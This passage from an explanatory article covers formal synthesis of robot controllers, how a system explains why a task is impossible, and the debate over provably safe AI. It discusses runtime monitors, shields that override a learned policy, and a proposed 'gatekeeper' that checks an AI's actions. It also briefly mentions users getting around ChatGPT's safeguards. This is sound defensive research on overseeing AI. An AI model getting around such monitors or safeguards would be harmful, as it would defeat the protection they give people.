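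Their supervisors do rely on every action eventually reporting some outcome. The lower-level software enforces this with time limits, and a timeout counts as a failure. A monitor can therefore check the assumption with a clock, which would be impossible if actions had unlimited time to report.

A designer can also allow the environment a limited number of violations. Extra propositions are used to count them, and the robot's requirements stay in force until the count passes the limit. Counting up to three takes two propositions, which can make the game four times as large. The hospital robot could tolerate a nurse who spends three steps in the kitchen, by waiting at the door and then catching up. Synthesis can establish whether such a controller exists, but the guarantee still doesn't cover a fourth step.

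The usual answer to violations that nobody planned for is a monitor and a backup. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for self-driving cars. Runtime monitors check whether the modelled conditions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. Software checks a couple of steps ahead whether a simpler controller could still recover from the state the advanced controller is about to reach. If it couldn't, the simpler controller takes over. This design still requires a proof that the simpler controller can recover, though not that the advanced one is safe over a whole mission. The recovery proof has assumptions too, and even a basic backup like stopping and calling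 for help is a poor one for a drone in the air.

### Small errors over long missions

The proposition "the user is in the kitchen" is a report from a tracking system. According to Conner and colleagues, synthesis guarantees that the supervisor responds correctly to whichever outcome is reported. The report's accuracy depends on the sensors and the fault-detection software. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the robot's own moves succeed. The logic treats "go to room B" as one step, but wheels slip, batteries run down, and a map of rooms doesn't include speed or momentum.

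Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved correct for n steps will work in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly on long missions:

| Chance of an error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
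| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A robot that updates once a second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift. To have a 99% chance of finishing the shift without an error, it would need an error rate below about one in 2.9 million steps.

The bound is often pessimistic because many errors are harmless. A tracker that loses the nurse for one second probably does no harm. But the calculation also requires the error rate to stay below ε at every step, whatever has happened before. An average measured over many shifts doesn't establish that, because a robot with the sun in its camera may still misread the scene for twenty minutes.

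Redundant sensors can help a lot. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 steps, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million steps. That moves the robot from the top row of the table to the bottom. Thick fog that blinds both sensors at once would break that independence and remove most of the benefit.

LTL adds another difficulty because it describes runs that never end. For any fixed ε above zero, the probability of n steps without an error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, tends to zero as n grows. If a single error can ruin the task, this calculation can give assurance that a robot will patrol for a limited time, but not that it will patrol forever, however good its sensors are.

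Probabilistic verification builds the errors into the model. Suppose each time the robot tries the doorway, it gets through with probability 90%, stays where it is with probability 9%, and wedges itself permanently with probability 1%. Reactive synthesis would find no plan that guarantees a crossing, since the robot might get wedged on the first attempt. A probabilistic analysis gives the chance p that the robot eventually gets through. Since p = 0.9 + 0.09p, p is about 98.9%.

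That may be good enough for one delivery, but the chance of completing 100 crossings is only about 33%. Dalrymple and colleagues mention logics for such requirements, including probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express "reach room B with probability at least 95%". The robot meets that requirement for one crossing but would fail it for 100.

These answers depend on accurate probabilities. If the robot wedges itself 2% of the time instead of the estimated 1%, and stays put 8% of the time, its chance of completing 100 crossings falls from 33% to 11%. Nobody has a trustworthy probability for where a particular nurse will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways people might behave and verifying the system against every one of them, which means treating that part of the model as adversarial again.

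### From the proof to the certificate

Getting from a proof to a moving robot also takes a good deal of ordinary software. In Conner and colleagues' system, separate programs generate the specification, translate it into the synthesizer's format, solve the game, merge equivalent states in the controller and build the executable. A bug in any of them could leave the robot running something the proof doesn't cover. The researchers prove that merging, which reduced the controller from 46 states to 27 for one simulated household task, preserves the controller's behaviour. They also forced actions to fail in simulation and confirmed that the supervisor responded as the audited strategy prescribed. But they say their audit doesn't establish the correctness of timing, physical execution or the middleware that carries messages between the robot's programs.

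Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so users needn't trust the far larger program that found it. They still have to trust that the formula describes the right system and that the hardware works as expected. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Certification authorities therefore treat a proof as one piece of evidence among several. In aviation, DO-333 (the formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C) lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, but they must still test the software on the target hardware.

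The rules are less settled for autonomous systems. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) point out that most conventional processes assume complete, precise requirements before the system goes into operation. A synthesized controller fits that assumption fairly well because it doesn't change after synthesis. They argue that systems that don't fit it, such as robots that keep learning, need new standards that allow certification to continue at runtime. They also describe "corroborative" verification, which combines formal methods with testing and checks whether their results agree.

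### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same conditions are central to a much larger debate about whether proofs could make powerful AI systems safe in the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim for mathematical proof in *Provably safe systems*, calling it "humanity's most powerful tool" for controlling artificial general intelligence because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Their whole argument depends on their claim that people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems.

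Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm, a point Martinez Suñe makes against a critic who thought the approach guaranteed a failure rate of zero.

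Proponents of formal verification argue mainly that testing cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Proponents also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for having a theory, but bridge engineers understood steel much better than anyone understands how people respond to an AI system.

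Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing library Hypothesis, is not opposed to formal methods. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that introducing a world model doesn't solve the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their output safe for humans. He thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

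Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature may be enough to prove that nothing overheats. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, rather than simulating a whole body. She concedes that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Synthesis for the hospital robot is conservative in the same way.

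Omohundro answers the DNA example differently in a comment on Ammann's post. He says the machine would only have to prove that every sequence it makes is on a list approved by a biosafety board. Such a proof is far more plausible, and it leaves the board to answer the biological question of which sequences are safe.

Hatfield-Dodds seems right that the difficulty has moved. Moving it can still be useful, because engineers can inspect and monitor a written assumption. In the same comment thread, he argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless if its advocates believed they had a guarantee. But if the guarantee is conditional, the operator needs a monitor to detect when the condition has failed. His stronger objection is that nobody has shown how to build a model that is both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to prove anything interesting about an open-ended setting. Another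 commenter asks what such a model of human psychology would look like. Ammann largely accepts the limit. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for domains such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The largest attempt to provide one has since changed course. This is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds and Dalrymple led. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because frontier models were improving so fast that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without its help. In *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification. It also thinks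 timely international agreement is now less likely on a "gatekeeper", a system that would check an AI's proposed actions before they take effect. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

Software is also where progress has been clearest. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports on "vericoding", in which AI systems write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. By the figures of Tegmark's own group, this succeeds 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The group is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. A messaging app is much easier to model than a hospital corridor, and these success rates are little evidence of whether anyone can write down true and useful assumptions about the corridor.

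## How does a machine find out why a task is impossible?

Failed synthesis proves that no controller exists, but it doesn't identify which requirements the user should reconsider. Two requirements out of thirty may be enough to make a task impossible, but the winning region depends on all thirty, so finding the two takes further computation. Software can search for a small set of requirements that no controller can meet, or for a strategy the environment can use to defeat every controller. Some methods use the strategy to find the requirements.

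### Four ways to fail

Raman and Kress-Gazit call a specification unsynthesizable if no controller can meet it. Such a specification is unsatisfiable if it fails in every environment. It is unrealizable if it could succeed in some environments, but the assumptions permit at least one in which every controller fails.

In both cases, the robot fails by deadlock or by livelock. A deadlocked robot has reached a state where its safety requirements leave it no permitted move. A livelocked robot can keep moving forever, but can never reach one of its goals without breaking a safety requirement. The 2014 paper *Unsynthesizable Cores* has an example of each combination:

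| | Deadlock | Livelock |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsatisfiable** | Start in the kitchen. Avoid the kitchen. | Start in the kitchen. Avoid hall_w. Patrol r3. |
| **Unrealizable** | Start in r5. If you sense a person, don't be in r5. If you sense a person, stay where you are. | Start at the left end of the hallway. Visit the goal at the right end. If you sense a person, don't enter r5. |

Every route from the kitchen to r3 goes through hall_w, and r5 lies between the robot's start and its goal. In all four examples, the robot must also keep its camera on. This order doesn't affect the outcome, so a good explanation should leave it out.

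The two hospital orders fail because of livelock. "Follow me" requires the robot to eventually reach any room the user visits. A robot waiting at the kitchen door always has a permitted move, but it never reaches the user.

An extra assumption can make an unrealizable task possible, as in the two-room game, but no assumption about people will create a second route to r3.

### Narrowing the failure to one goal

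An earlier algorithm by Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, works out which of the four cases applies. To find deadlocks, it builds a set of losing states, starting with those in which some permitted sensor reading leaves the robot without a permitted move. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the game into the set, until the set stops growing. If the set contains a possible starting state, the environment can force a deadlock. This is the same kind of fixpoint computation as in synthesis, but from the environment's side.

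Deadlocks are easy to write by accident. In one example, a robot plays hide-and-seek. It must start by counting and continue until it hears a whistle, start hiding when it has found the other player, and never hide and count at once. But the specification allows the environment to report "target found" while the robot is still counting. The robot must then start hiding and keep counting, which the specification forbids it to do at the same time.

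For a livelock, the algorithm starts with no goals and adds them one at a time until synthesis fails. It then treats the last goal it added as the cause.

The user then sees that goal highlighted, along with all of the robot's safety requirements, including the camera order. Early messages from their LTLMoP toolkit were similarly vague. Slides by Raman and Kress-Gazit (2011), *Analyzing Unsynthesizable High-Level Robot Specifications in LTLMoP*, include a message that the environment can force a safety violation, with no further detail.

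The algorithm also detects the opposite mistake, a specification that looks achievable only because its assumptions contradict each other. If the user assumes that the robot both senses and doesn't sense a person, any controller satisfies the specification. Synthesis then returns an automaton with no transitions, which would leave the robot at its starting point forever. The software warns the user when this happens.

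### Minimal cores

A more useful report would leave out the requirements that don't matter. For a specification φₑ ⇒ φᵣ, with assumptions φₑ and robot requirements φᵣ, Raman and Kress-Gazit define a minimal unsynthesizable core as a part φ* of φᵣ that has two properties:

- No controller can meet φₑ ⇒ φ*.
- For every strictly smaller part φ′ of φ*, some controller can meet φₑ ⇒ φ′.

The assumptions stay fixed throughout.

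Checking the second property for a core with ten members takes only ten tests, each leaving out one member, even though the core has 1,023 strictly smaller parts. A controller that meets a set of requirements also meets any selection from it, so dropping requirements never makes a possible task impossible. If the task becomes possible whichever single member is removed, it is also possible when several are removed.

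A minimal core need not be the smallest one. Suppose a user orders the robot to start in the kitchen, avoid the kitchen, avoid hall_w and patrol r3. The first two orders contradict each other, so they form a minimal core. The starting position, the ban on hall_w and the patrol form another. Removing any member from either core would resolve its conflict, so both are minimal, but only the pair is the smallest. Raman and Kress-Gazit settle for minimal cores because they knew of no practical algorithm for finding the smallest, while many solvers could already compute minimal ones for propositional formulas.

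### Unrolling the task into a propositional formula

For unsatisfiable tasks, the software uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a propositional formula. Propositional formulas have no temporal operators, so the software first "unrolls" the task, giving each proposition a separate copy for each time step. For example, kitchen(0) means the robot is in the kitchen at step 0. The depth, d, sets the number of steps.

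In the simplest example, "Start in the kitchen" becomes the clause kitchen(0), and "Avoid the kitchen" becomes a set of clauses that includes ¬kitchen(0). These two clauses cannot both be true. When a list of clauses is unsatisfiable, the solver returns a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which here is this pair. The software has recorded which sentence produced each clause, so it can trace the pair back to the two orders.

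Other deadlocks take longer to appear. Suppose a robot that isn't hiding must hide at the next step, and a robot that is hiding must both hide and not hide at the next step. A robot that starts not hiding can make one move and then has none. Checking only the first move finds nothing wrong, so the software increases the depth until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. This always happens eventually for an unsatisfiable task that deadlocks.

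For a livelock, the software also requires the robot to be at its goal at the last step. The kitchen-to-r3 task then becomes:

| Source | What the formula requires at depth d |
|---|---|
| Start in the kitchen. | kitchen(0) |
| Avoid hall_w. | ¬hall_w(0), …, ¬hall_w(d) |
| Always activate your camera. | camera(1), …, camera(d+1) |
| Patrol r3. | r3(d) |
| The map | At each step, the robot stays put or moves to an adjacent room. |

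The formula is unsatisfiable at every depth d, but the core depends on d. If d is too small, the robot couldn't reach r3 in time even if it were allowed into hall_w. The starting position, the goal and the map then contradict each other without the ban, so the solver can return a core that leaves the ban out. The user would conclude that the building's layout makes the task impossible. If d is large enough, the robot could reach r3 through hall_w, so there is no contradiction without the ban. The core then consists of the starting position, the ban, the patrol and the map. The camera clauses never appear in the core, because nothing else in the formula conflicts with them.

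The paper inconsistently lists depth 3 as both too small and large enough. By its formula, depth 3 is enough if the shortest route from the kitchen to r3 through hall_w takes three moves, and too small if it takes four.

The number of distinct states is a safe upper limit on the depth, but it can be enormous. Raman and Kress-Gazit had no efficient way to find the smallest useful depth, so they used 15 steps in their examples unless they stated otherwise. That is ample for a small building, but in a large one it could produce the misleading cores it was meant to prevent.

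### Using the environment's strategy to fix the sensor values

This method doesn't carry over directly to unrealizable tasks. If the solver could choose the sensor values freely, it would pick ones that let the robot succeed, such as readings that show an empty hallway. To show that the environment can make the robot fail, the software might have to try every sequence of sensor values, and two sensors over 15 steps allow more than a billion.

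A counterstrategy narrows this search to the sequences of sensor values that keep the robot from completing its task. It is a finite automaton in which each state gives the next sensor values, the robot's permitted replies, and the number of a goal that the environment is preventing. The software copies these sensor values into the formula as fixed facts, then runs the SAT solver.

In the deadlock version of the r5 task, the robot starts in r5 and the environment turns on the person sensor. The counterstrategy has only one state, with no permitted reply. Since the failure happens in a single step, the software needs to unroll only that step, and the solver finds this core:

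r5(0) ∧ person(1) ∧ (person(1) ⇒ ¬r5(1)) ∧ (person(1) ⇒ (r5(1) ⇔ r5(0)))

The robot is in r5 and senses a person. One rule requires it to be out of r5 at step 1, and the other requires it to stay where it is. The solver leaves the camera order out of the core. If the counterstrategy contains several deadlocked states, the software combines their cores.

In the livelock version, the robot starts at the left end of the hallway, and the environment keeps the person sensor on. The robot can wander among the first four regions forever but never enter r5. The software sets person(i) to true at every step, unrolls the safety requirements and requires the robot to be at the goal at step d. The core contains the starting position, the rule about r5, the goal and the map.

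The choice of depth matters here too. According to the paper, depths up to 8 give a core containing only the map, and depth 9 gives the right answer. Depth 8 should be enough, though, because the workspace has nine regions and no shortest route through them takes more than eight moves. As a rule of thumb, Raman and Kress-Gazit suggest using the greatest distance between two states of the counterstrategy. In their own example, the counterstrategy has four states in a row, so the rule gives a depth of 3. This is much too small because the counterstrategy covers only the part of the hallway where the robot is trapped, not the rest of the way to the goal.

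Keeping one sensor on is a simple strategy because it ignores what the robot does. A countertrace is a fixed sequence of sensor values that defeats every possible robot. Many unrealizable tasks don't have one. In another of their examples, a robot starts on the deck of a house and must visit the porch. It must not enter the kitchen when it senses a person, or the living room when it senses a fire. The user assumes that a person and a fire never appear together.

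From the deck, the robot's route to the porch is through the kitchen, so the environment blocks that route by making a person appear. If the robot moves to the bedroom, it could continue through the living room, so the environment replaces the person with a fire. If the robot returns to the deck, the person reappears. The environment can keep the robot away from the porch forever, but only by reacting to where the robot goes.

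No fixed sequence would work. If the sequence showed a person at every step, the robot could go through the bedroom and the living room. If it ever showed anything else after the first step, the robot could wait on the deck until that step and then enter the kitchen.

Raman and Kress-Gazit tried encoding all paths through such counterstrategies, but the solver often returned a core made up of constraints that the encoding had added, not of the user's requirements. They therefore use the SAT method for livelocks only if the counterstrategy is a countertrace, which they test by checking that all its paths have the same sensor values.

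A counterstrategy is also useful without a core. In LTLMoP, the user can play as the robot against the counterstrategy. If she attempts a forbidden move, such as following someone into the kitchen, the software solves a one-step SAT problem to find the instruction that the move would violate.

### Removing requirements one at a time

Their third method keeps the starting state and the goal at fault, and removes the safety requirements one at a time, in order. After each removal it checks whether the task has become possible, and puts the requirement back only if it has. The method needs neither a depth nor a countertrace.

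In the deck-and-porch task, the user has also ordered the robot to leave its radio off. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Remove the rule about people and the kitchen. The robot can now get to the porch through the kitchen, so the rule goes back.
2. Remove the rule about fire and the living room. The robot can now go through the bedroom and the living room, so this rule goes back too.
3. Remove the radio order. The task is still impossible, so the order is irrelevant and stays out.

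The remaining specification is minimal with respect to the safety requirements. The procedure kept each remaining safety requirement because the task became possible without it, and discarding other requirements later can't make a possible task impossible again. The method is complete because it relies only on the synthesis algorithm's yes-or-no answer, which is correct for every GR(1) specification. The same procedure works for deadlocks if the goal is replaced with one that is always true.

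The proof assumes that the goal identified as the cause is impossible even without the other goals, which isn't always true. Suppose a robot can go from room A to room B but not back, and must visit both again and again. It can achieve either goal alone by staying in one room. If the software adds the goal of visiting A first and then B, it will identify the visit to B as the cause. The removal procedure keeps only that goal, so it starts from a task that is already possible. Removing any safety requirement leaves the task possible, so the procedure puts each one back and returns them all. Making the goals removable as well would avoid this.

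The one-at-a-time method needs one realizability check for each safety requirement, instead of a single check and some calls to a SAT solver. Each check can be slow when there are many states, although it doesn't have to construct a counterstrategy. On a 1.3 GHz laptop-class processor, most of the SAT calls in the paper took less than a millisecond. Each check in the one-at-a-time method took about five milliseconds for the deck-and-porch task. At that speed, checking a specification with 30 safety requirements would take 0.15 seconds, which no user would notice. SAT calls can be slow too, and took about a minute each in one variant of the "Follow me" task. Raman and Kress-Gazit left a systematic comparison of the two approaches to future work.

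Their evaluation uses two specifications from their earlier papers. In the deck-and-porch task, the old analysis highlighted the goal and every safety requirement, while the new one highlights only the safety requirements that keep the robot away from the porch. The conflict in the other specification, for a robot that patrols a house, is harder to spot. The robot must radio for help when it sees a person, stay put while radioing, and keep out of the porch unless it is carrying a hazardous item. It starts in the porch carrying nothing, so it deadlocks if a person appears. The old analysis highlighted every initial condition and safety requirement. The new core is much smaller, and removing any of its sentences makes the specification achievable.

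These examples show that the methods can find conflicts that a reader might miss. The examples don't show how often the methods succeed on specifications that other people write, or how well they work on specifications with hundreds of requirements.

### Earlier work and engineering tools

Hardware designers had similar problems before roboticists did. According to Raman and Kress-Gazit, Cimatti and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic information for realizability*, found cores by repeatedly removing unhelpful constraints and calling an external realizability checker. The 2014 paper uses the same idea as a fallback, but its main advantage is that the SAT methods avoid most of those calls.

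The counterstrategies come from *Debugging formal specifications using simple counterstrategies* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2009), which also introduced countertraces. Countertraces take a lot of computation to find, so Raman and Kress-Gazit don't search for one and only check whether they already have it. In later work, Könighofer and colleagues also removed output signals that make no difference. For instance, if an impossible task stays impossible whatever the robot does with its camera, an engineer can ignore the camera.

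Spectra, the specification language that Maoz and Ringert used for their forklift, includes tools for both kinds of explanation. To find a core, it uses delta debugging, a general technique for shrinking a failing input, which tries discarding large groups of requirements before small ones. If 64 guarantees are impossible together and the first 32 are impossible by themselves, a single test rules out the other 32, while removing them one at a time would take 32 tests. The advantage is greatest when the core is small, and disappears if nearly every guarantee belongs to it. Spectra looks for a minimal subset of all the guarantees, so it can identify a combination of goals as the cause, as well as a single goal.

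Spectra can also generate a counterstrategy, but an automaton that lists every state may be too large for an engineer to read. Maoz, Ringert and a colleague developed a much smaller symbolic version, the Justice Violations Transition System. It labels its parts with invariants, statements that remain true while the environment carries out that part of its strategy. For the deck-and-porch task, one invariant would be that the robot is on the deck or in the bedroom. An engineer could understand the trap from that statement without following the robot back and forth. Computing this version symbolically also avoids the slow step of listing the states.

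### Explaining why a safety shield can't exist

All these methods work with true-or-false propositions. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) extends the search for explanations to specifications that contain numbers. A shield is a synthesized component that monitors a program trained by trial and error and overrides it only when its next action would break a safety requirement. If the shield's specification is unrealizable, no shield can guarantee safety.

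Their explanations are finite strategies for the environment. In their first example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the system answers with an integer y. There are two rules:

- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
- If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x.

The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2. At the second step, y must be above 1 and below 2, but no integer lies between them. This explanation is unconditional, because the environment plays the same numbers whatever the system does.

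To find it, the software unrolls the specification over k steps and checks whether some values x(0), …, x(k−1) make the system break a rule for all values y(0), …, y(k−1). It starts with k = 1 and then increases k. It treats any obligation that falls after the last step as met, so any violation it finds is real. In the example, the formula has no solution for k = 1 but has one for k = 2.

Often the environment can win only by reacting to the system. In these cases, the software alternates the quantifiers: there is an x(0) such that for every y(0) there is an x(1), and so on. The resulting conditional explanation gives the environment's later moves as functions of the system's earlier ones.

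A larger example has explanations of both kinds. One takes four steps and doesn't require the environment to observe the system. The other takes only two, but the environment has to observe y between them. The environment first plays 7, and one rule then requires the next y to be above 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise. If the current y is negative, the environment plays 10, which requires the next y to be below 10, and no integer lies between 9 and 10. Otherwise it plays 18, which requires the next y to be above 18, and no integer is both above 18 and at most 9.

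Rodríguez and colleagues prefer explanations that are short and involve few observations, but have no general rule for choosing when these two criteria conflict. They say both kinds of explanation can be useful, and their drone case study supports this. They trained the drone to reach a target while avoiding four circular danger zones, then found that its collision-avoidance shield was unrealizable because of the wind.

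In the unconditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle. Under the simulator's default settings, the wind can shift the drone by up to 0.6 units per step along each axis, and the drone can correct by at most 0.5. In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust, but then a stronger one hits it from the opposite direction. A designer could learn from the first explanation that the specification allows too much wind, and from the second that it allows the wind to reverse unrealistically from one step to the next.

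The software can solve these formulas in two ways. It can give them directly to a solver that handles arithmetic. Or it can replace the numbers with a finite set of cases, such as x < 2 and x = 2, use a solver for propositional formulas with quantifiers, and convert the answer back into numbers. The researchers tested both methods on 16 specifications, two versions of each of eight industrial benchmarks.

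| Search | Depth | Via finite cases | Directly with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 50 steps | 0.4–0.6 seconds | 0.5–0.9 seconds |
| Unconditional | 100 steps | 8–14 seconds | 11–19 seconds |
| Conditional | 10 steps | all 16 finished, in 6–89 minutes | 11 of 16 finished |
| Conditional | 20 steps | 8 of 16 finished | 3 of 16 finished |

The times for finite cases leave out the initial conversion, which took 3 to 7 seconds. Rodríguez and colleagues say this approach soon becomes faster despite the conversion. Their results support this only weakly for unconditional explanations. With the conversion included, the approach is much slower at 50 steps, and at 100 steps it is faster on only 9 of the 16 specifications. Its advantage is much clearer for conditional explanations.

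Any explanation that either search finds is correct. The unconditional search can miss a failure, because many unrealizable specifications have no fixed winning sequence. Given enough steps and time, the conditional search will find an explanation for any unrealizable safety specification in the fragment considered. The benchmarks need up to 100 steps, because some requirements apply within 0.2 seconds and others over 20 seconds. The conditional search could always handle 10 steps, which cover two seconds at 0.2 seconds per step. The method deals only with safety, so it can't explain a livelock.

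### What a single core leaves out

An environment strategy shows how the robot loses, and a core shows which requirements make the loss unavoidable. A task may have many cores, but most tools return only one. Suppose the nurse tells her robot to follow her, avoid the kitchen and avoid the lounge. "Follow me" conflicts with each ban separately. If the software reports only the conflict with the kitchen ban, she may lift that ban and then be refused again because of the lounge. If she had seen both cores, she might instead have dropped "Follow me", the only order that appears in both.

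The number of minimal cores can grow very quickly. If two corridors lead to the pharmacy and the user has banned the robot from two rooms along each, there are four minimal cores, each consisting of the order to visit the pharmacy and one ban from each corridor. With ten such corridors, there would be 1,024.

In this example, lifting any single ban doesn't make the task possible, because the other ban on the same corridor still blocks the way. Removing one requirement from a minimal core makes that core possible, but not necessarily the whole task. To make the whole task possible, the user has to drop at least one requirement from every core. For the house-patrol robot, removing any one sentence of the core was enough to fix the specification, which can happen only if there are no other cores.

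The core the user sees can depend on the order of her sentences. The one-at-a-time method is more likely to discard the requirements it tests early, so those it tests late tend to end up in the core. A designer could first test the requirements the user can't give up, making the core more likely to contain ones she might change. Könighofer and colleagues computed diagnoses from many cores. A diagnosis gives an engineer more information than a single core does, but it requires many more realizability checks.

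A core also takes the map and the assumptions as given. LTLMoP adds the map to the specification automatically, so if somebody forgot to draw a door, the core may include orders that are reasonable in the real building. A missing assumption has the same effect. In the original version of the house-patrol task in *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, the user assumes that the robot never sees a person while it is in the porch, and synthesis produces an automaton with 216 states. Raman and Kress-Gazit created the deadlock by deleting that assumption. The core consists of rules that were harmless before the deletion. It can't include the deleted assumption, because a core contains only requirements that are in the specification.

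## How is the reason told to someone who does not read logic?

A nurse who has never seen a temporal operator can't act on a core, because it is a set of formulas. If she tells the robot both "Go to the kitchen" and "Don't go to the kitchen", the core contains the ban □¬kitchen, the goal □◇memory, and the rule that makes memory true once the robot has been in the kitchen. She never typed the word "memory". To tell her what went wrong, the software has to trace these formulas back to her sentences, which is much easier if it recorded how it translated the sentences into formulas.

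*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presented a system that keeps such a record. Lignos and colleagues later extended it to explain unrealizable tasks as well as unsatisfiable ones, and tested how well it interpreted English from people who had never used it.

### From a sentence to a formula

The language component is called SLURP, short for Situated Language Understanding Robot Platform. Given the order "Carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms", it works as follows:

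1. A tagger labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and a parser arranges the words into a tree of phrases.
2. The software adds the missing subject. English orders leave out "you", and putting in an understood subject lets the same rules handle orders and statements.
3. SLURP looks up the verb in VerbNet, a large database of verbs and the kinds of arguments they take. "Carry", "lug" and "haul" belong to one group. One pattern for this group has places for who carries, what, from where and to where. If several patterns fit the sentence, SLURP chooses the one that fills the most roles.
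4. Templates for the command generate the formulas. "All patient rooms" becomes a separate delivery for each room that the designer has tagged "patient".

The tagger and the parser are general-purpose tools not trained on robot commands, but the templates are written by hand. Adding a simple verb takes little work. The researchers added "defuse" for their experiment by mapping it to a single robot action. "Carry" is much harder because its formulas must make the robot pick things up only at the source and only when its grip is empty, and put them down only at the destination. Someone who knows LTL has to write these formulas, though only once.

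A US Army laboratory moved the system's language interface to its own Packbot robot in four days without the project team's help, according to *SUBTLE*, the final report of the Army-funded project behind the system (Marcus, Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2016). The team then ran a six-hour workshop at the laboratory on how to add verbs.

### The generation tree

As SLURP translates, it stores each step in a generation tree. The user's sentence is the root, the formulas are the leaves, and the nodes in between are short English descriptions. "Go to the lounge" has one branch labelled "Visit 'lounge'", which holds the goal and the memory rule. A second branch records that the robot starts without having visited the lounge, and holds the formula that sets the memory to false.

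When synthesis fails, the software finds the leaves in the core and follows the branches up to the root. For the two kitchen orders, it names the goal that the robot can't achieve, then lists the sentences responsible, each with the description that connects it to a formula. "Go to the kitchen" appears twice, once as the goal and once among the causes, because it produced two of the three formulas.

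The older LTLMoP interface only highlighted the sentences that made the task impossible. The descriptions in the tree also show the user how the software interpreted each sentence, so she can notice a misreading. The robot in the Army project allows the same check before it sets out. When a commander tells it to search the library, the classroom and the lab, it confirms each search separately.

During execution, the software can also answer the question "What are you doing?" by looking up the controller's current goal in the tree. Since "Follow me" becomes a separate goal for each room, the answer can name the room the robot is heading for. Lignos and colleagues hope that such answers will help users keep trusting the robot when it behaves oddly. Their example is a robot that takes a long detour to the kitchen because the user has banned it from the dining room. When asked what it is doing,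 the robot replies that it is trying to visit the kitchen, which is true but doesn't explain the detour.

### Three hospital tasks that fail

The map of the small hospital has twelve areas: six patient rooms, three stretches of hallway, a lounge, a kitchen and a closet. In the first failing task, the user gives four orders:

- Don't activate your camera in any restricted area.
- Avoid the lounge.
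- Start in hall_c.
- Always activate your camera.

Every area except the lounge, the kitchen and the closet is restricted, so the first order becomes nine separate bans. The core contains only the three for hall_c, hall_n and hall_w. The robot starts in hall_c, and after one step it can be in any of these hallways or in the lounge. It must have its camera on by then, but the camera is forbidden in all three hallways.

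The task would be possible without "avoid the lounge", even though that requirement seems unrelated to cameras. The robot could step from hall_c into the lounge, switch its camera on as it did so, and stay there. The starting position also belongs in the core, because a robot that started in the closet could film there forever.

The core helps because a user looking for the fault herself would probably check only the orders that mention the camera. But the software only lists "Avoid the lounge" among the causes. The researchers explain how the robot could have escaped into the lounge, which a nurse would have to work out herself. The list also includes the requirement that the robot not begin in the lounge, which looks unnecessary because a robot that begins in hall_c can't begin in the lounge.

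In the second task, the robot starts in the closet and must carry meals from the kitchen to all six patient rooms without entering the public rooms, which are the lounge and hall_c. This is a livelock because the robot can't reach every patient without going through hall_c. The software highlights the branches of the tree that cause the conflict. These separate the ban on hall_c from the ban on the lounge, so the user can see that she only needs to exempt hall_c.

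However, the software analyses one goal at a time, and here it selected the delivery to room r1. The user doesn't learn whether the other five deliveries are blocked too.

The third task is "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". Listing these two sentences would not show the user when they conflict. Lignos and colleagues note that even people sometimes find it hard to sum up why an unrealizable task fails, so they let the user find out by playing a game as the robot against the environment's counterstrategy.

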